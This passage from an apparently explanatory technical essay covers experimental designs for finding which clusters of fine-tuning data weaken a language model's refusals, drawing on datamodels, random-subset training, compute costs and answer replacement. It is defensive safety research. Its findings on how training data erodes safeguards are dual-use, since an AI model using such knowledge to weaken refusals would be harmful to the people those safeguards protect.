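A developer could also learn more from each run by using the ASR itself instead of a yes-or-no event, which treats a rise of 16 points the same as a rise of 60. If ASRs follow bell curves of equal width, 80 runs using the ASR are about as informative as 200 using a yes-or-no event. GradShield's measure, the preference for "I" over "Sure", might be even more informative.

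### Random assignment

Design 2 assigns clusters to runs at random, so a strong result supports a causal reading in a way that side-effect reports can't. Doctors choose drugs for a reason, and patients often take several together, so Bangard and colleagues need a logistic regression to separate a drug that causes a side effect from others that doctors often prescribe with it. In Design 2, no cluster systematically accompanies another. There are also no duplicate reports, lawsuits or news stories to distort the counts.

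Some harmless clusters will still, by chance, share unusually many runs with a harmful one. Among 1,000 clusters, the harmless one with the most overlap would be in about 27 of a harmful cluster's 40 runs, compared with 20 on average, so it could look harmful too. Analyzing all the clusters jointly would help to separate the two.

The causal effect also applies only to training on random halves of the data. Suppose 20 clusters consist mostly of lists, and any one of them is enough to weaken refusals fully. A run that leaves out one of these clusters will almost certainly include others, so refusals still weaken. A cluster makes a difference only when the other 19 are all absent, which happens in about one run in 500,000. None of the 20 would be a signal, although together they caused all the damage. This is another case of masking, caused here by the training data of each run.

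Smaller subsets would reduce this kind of masking. If each run used a tenth of the data, about 14% of runs would contain none of the other 19 list clusters. If the developer already suspected lists, they could instead put all the lists into one cluster.

### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, developed a general method of this kind for image classifiers. They trained 300,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures. For each picture they wanted to study, they fitted a linear formula to the results:

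predicted output = θ₀ + Σ θᵢ zᵢ

zᵢ is 1 if training example i was in the subset and 0 if not, and the weight θᵢ estimates how much including the example changes the output. The output was the model's margin, which is the logit for the correct label minus the highest logit for any wrong label. They rejected a record of right and wrong answers because it discards information about the model's confidence.

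The formula's predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average results of training on new random halves. The correlation was 0.96 for the effects of removing particular groups of pictures, which are closer to what a developer filtering data would want to predict.

Ilyas and colleagues also examined a simpler method, which compares runs with and without an example, as a PRR does. Researchers in causal inference call the difference an average treatment effect. With enough runs on random halves, this difference matches the weights from an ordinary linear regression, apart from a scaling factor. In practice the datamodels predicted results better, partly because they used a penalty that sets most weights to zero. A fit to 300,000 models without the penalty was less accurate than a fit to 10,000 with it. Design 2 would need such a penalty too, since 80 runs can't determine 1,000 separate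 weights.

Subset size also mattered. Ilyas and colleagues found that smaller subsets tend to reveal the effects of large groups of examples, while larger subsets are better for effects that depend on a few. The invented list clusters would therefore need small subsets. A developer who doesn't know whether the damage comes from a few examples or many would have to try more than one size.

A linear formula may not predict refusals as accurately as it predicted image labels. Springer and colleagues argue that damage to safeguards grows much faster than the movement that causes it, so two clusters together could do far more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

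### The cost of repeated training

Each CIFAR-10 model took 17 seconds to train on one A100 GPU, so the 300,000 models took about 1,400 GPU-hours. Language models take much longer. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 12 and 14 billion parameters on the same kind of GPU, using LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added parameters. Each run took between 1,708 and 7,371 seconds. At 1,708 seconds each, 300,000 runs would take over 140,000 GPU-hours. *DsDm* (2024), which uses datamodels to choose training data for language models, also describes estimation by repeated training as compute-intensive.

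Eighty runs are feasible, since at these speeds they would take between 38 and 164 GPU-hours in total. One of the datasets in those experiments had 8,747 examples, so eighty runs on 25,000 examples might take about three times as long, or very roughly 110 to 470 GPU-hours. By comparison, scoring all of Tulu 3 by gradient took about eight GPU-hours. Testing refusals after each run would add to the total.

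Wang, Xu and colleagues propose a substitute for training that needs less compute. They average the aligned model's representations of the training examples and add a multiple of this average to the model's representations while it answers test requests. This is meant to imitate a model trained on the data. It took about 450 seconds for the same 14-billion-parameter model. The table shows how well the method predicted the share of unsafe responses, which was 40.75% before fine-tuning.

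| Training data | After fine-tuning | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions, some on safety topics | 41.85% | 47.25% |
| Ordinary instructions, none on safety topics | 44.85% | 52.10% |
| Secure code | 47.85% | 45.05% |
| Insecure code | 45.40% | 44.85% |

All four predictions correctly show an increase, but their order is wrong. Secure code did the most damage but ranked third in the predictions. The researchers also tried a range of multiples and reported the best result, which a developer without the true answer could not do. The method therefore isn't accurate enough to replace the runs in Design 2. It also predicts only the effect of a whole dataset, and the researchers leave the search for individual examples to future work.

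### Replacing answers with the model's own

The two designs would work better together. A developer could use Design 1 to choose a few suspicious features and Design 2 to test them, which would greatly reduce the multiple-testing problem. If Design 1 narrowed the search to five features, the threshold for a single harmful one would be a p-value of 0.01. In a test that looked only for harm, a result of 12 falls against three would just meet that threshold.

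The aligned model's answers could also improve the training runs. In Design 2, leaving out a cluster removes both its prompts and its answers, so either could cause a difference in refusals. The developer could instead keep the prompts in every run and, in a random half of the runs, replace the answers that have the suspicious feature with the aligned model's answers to the same prompts.

Both groups of runs would then have the same prompts and the same number of examples. The runs with the aligned model's own answers would give the expected number of falls in refusals, so any excess in the runs with the dataset's answers would be due to the difference between the two sets of answers. It could still be hard to tell which feature of the answers was responsible. If most of the answers with anecdotes are also unusually long, replacing them changes the length as well as removing the anecdotes.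 The developer could have the model rewrite the answers without the anecdotes but at the same length, much as He and colleagues changed only the format of answers when they tested lists.

Replacement can't detect harm caused by the prompts, for the same reason that Design 1 can't. To test whether a collection has too many maths questions, a developer would have to remove both the questions and their answers and put examples on other subjects in their place.
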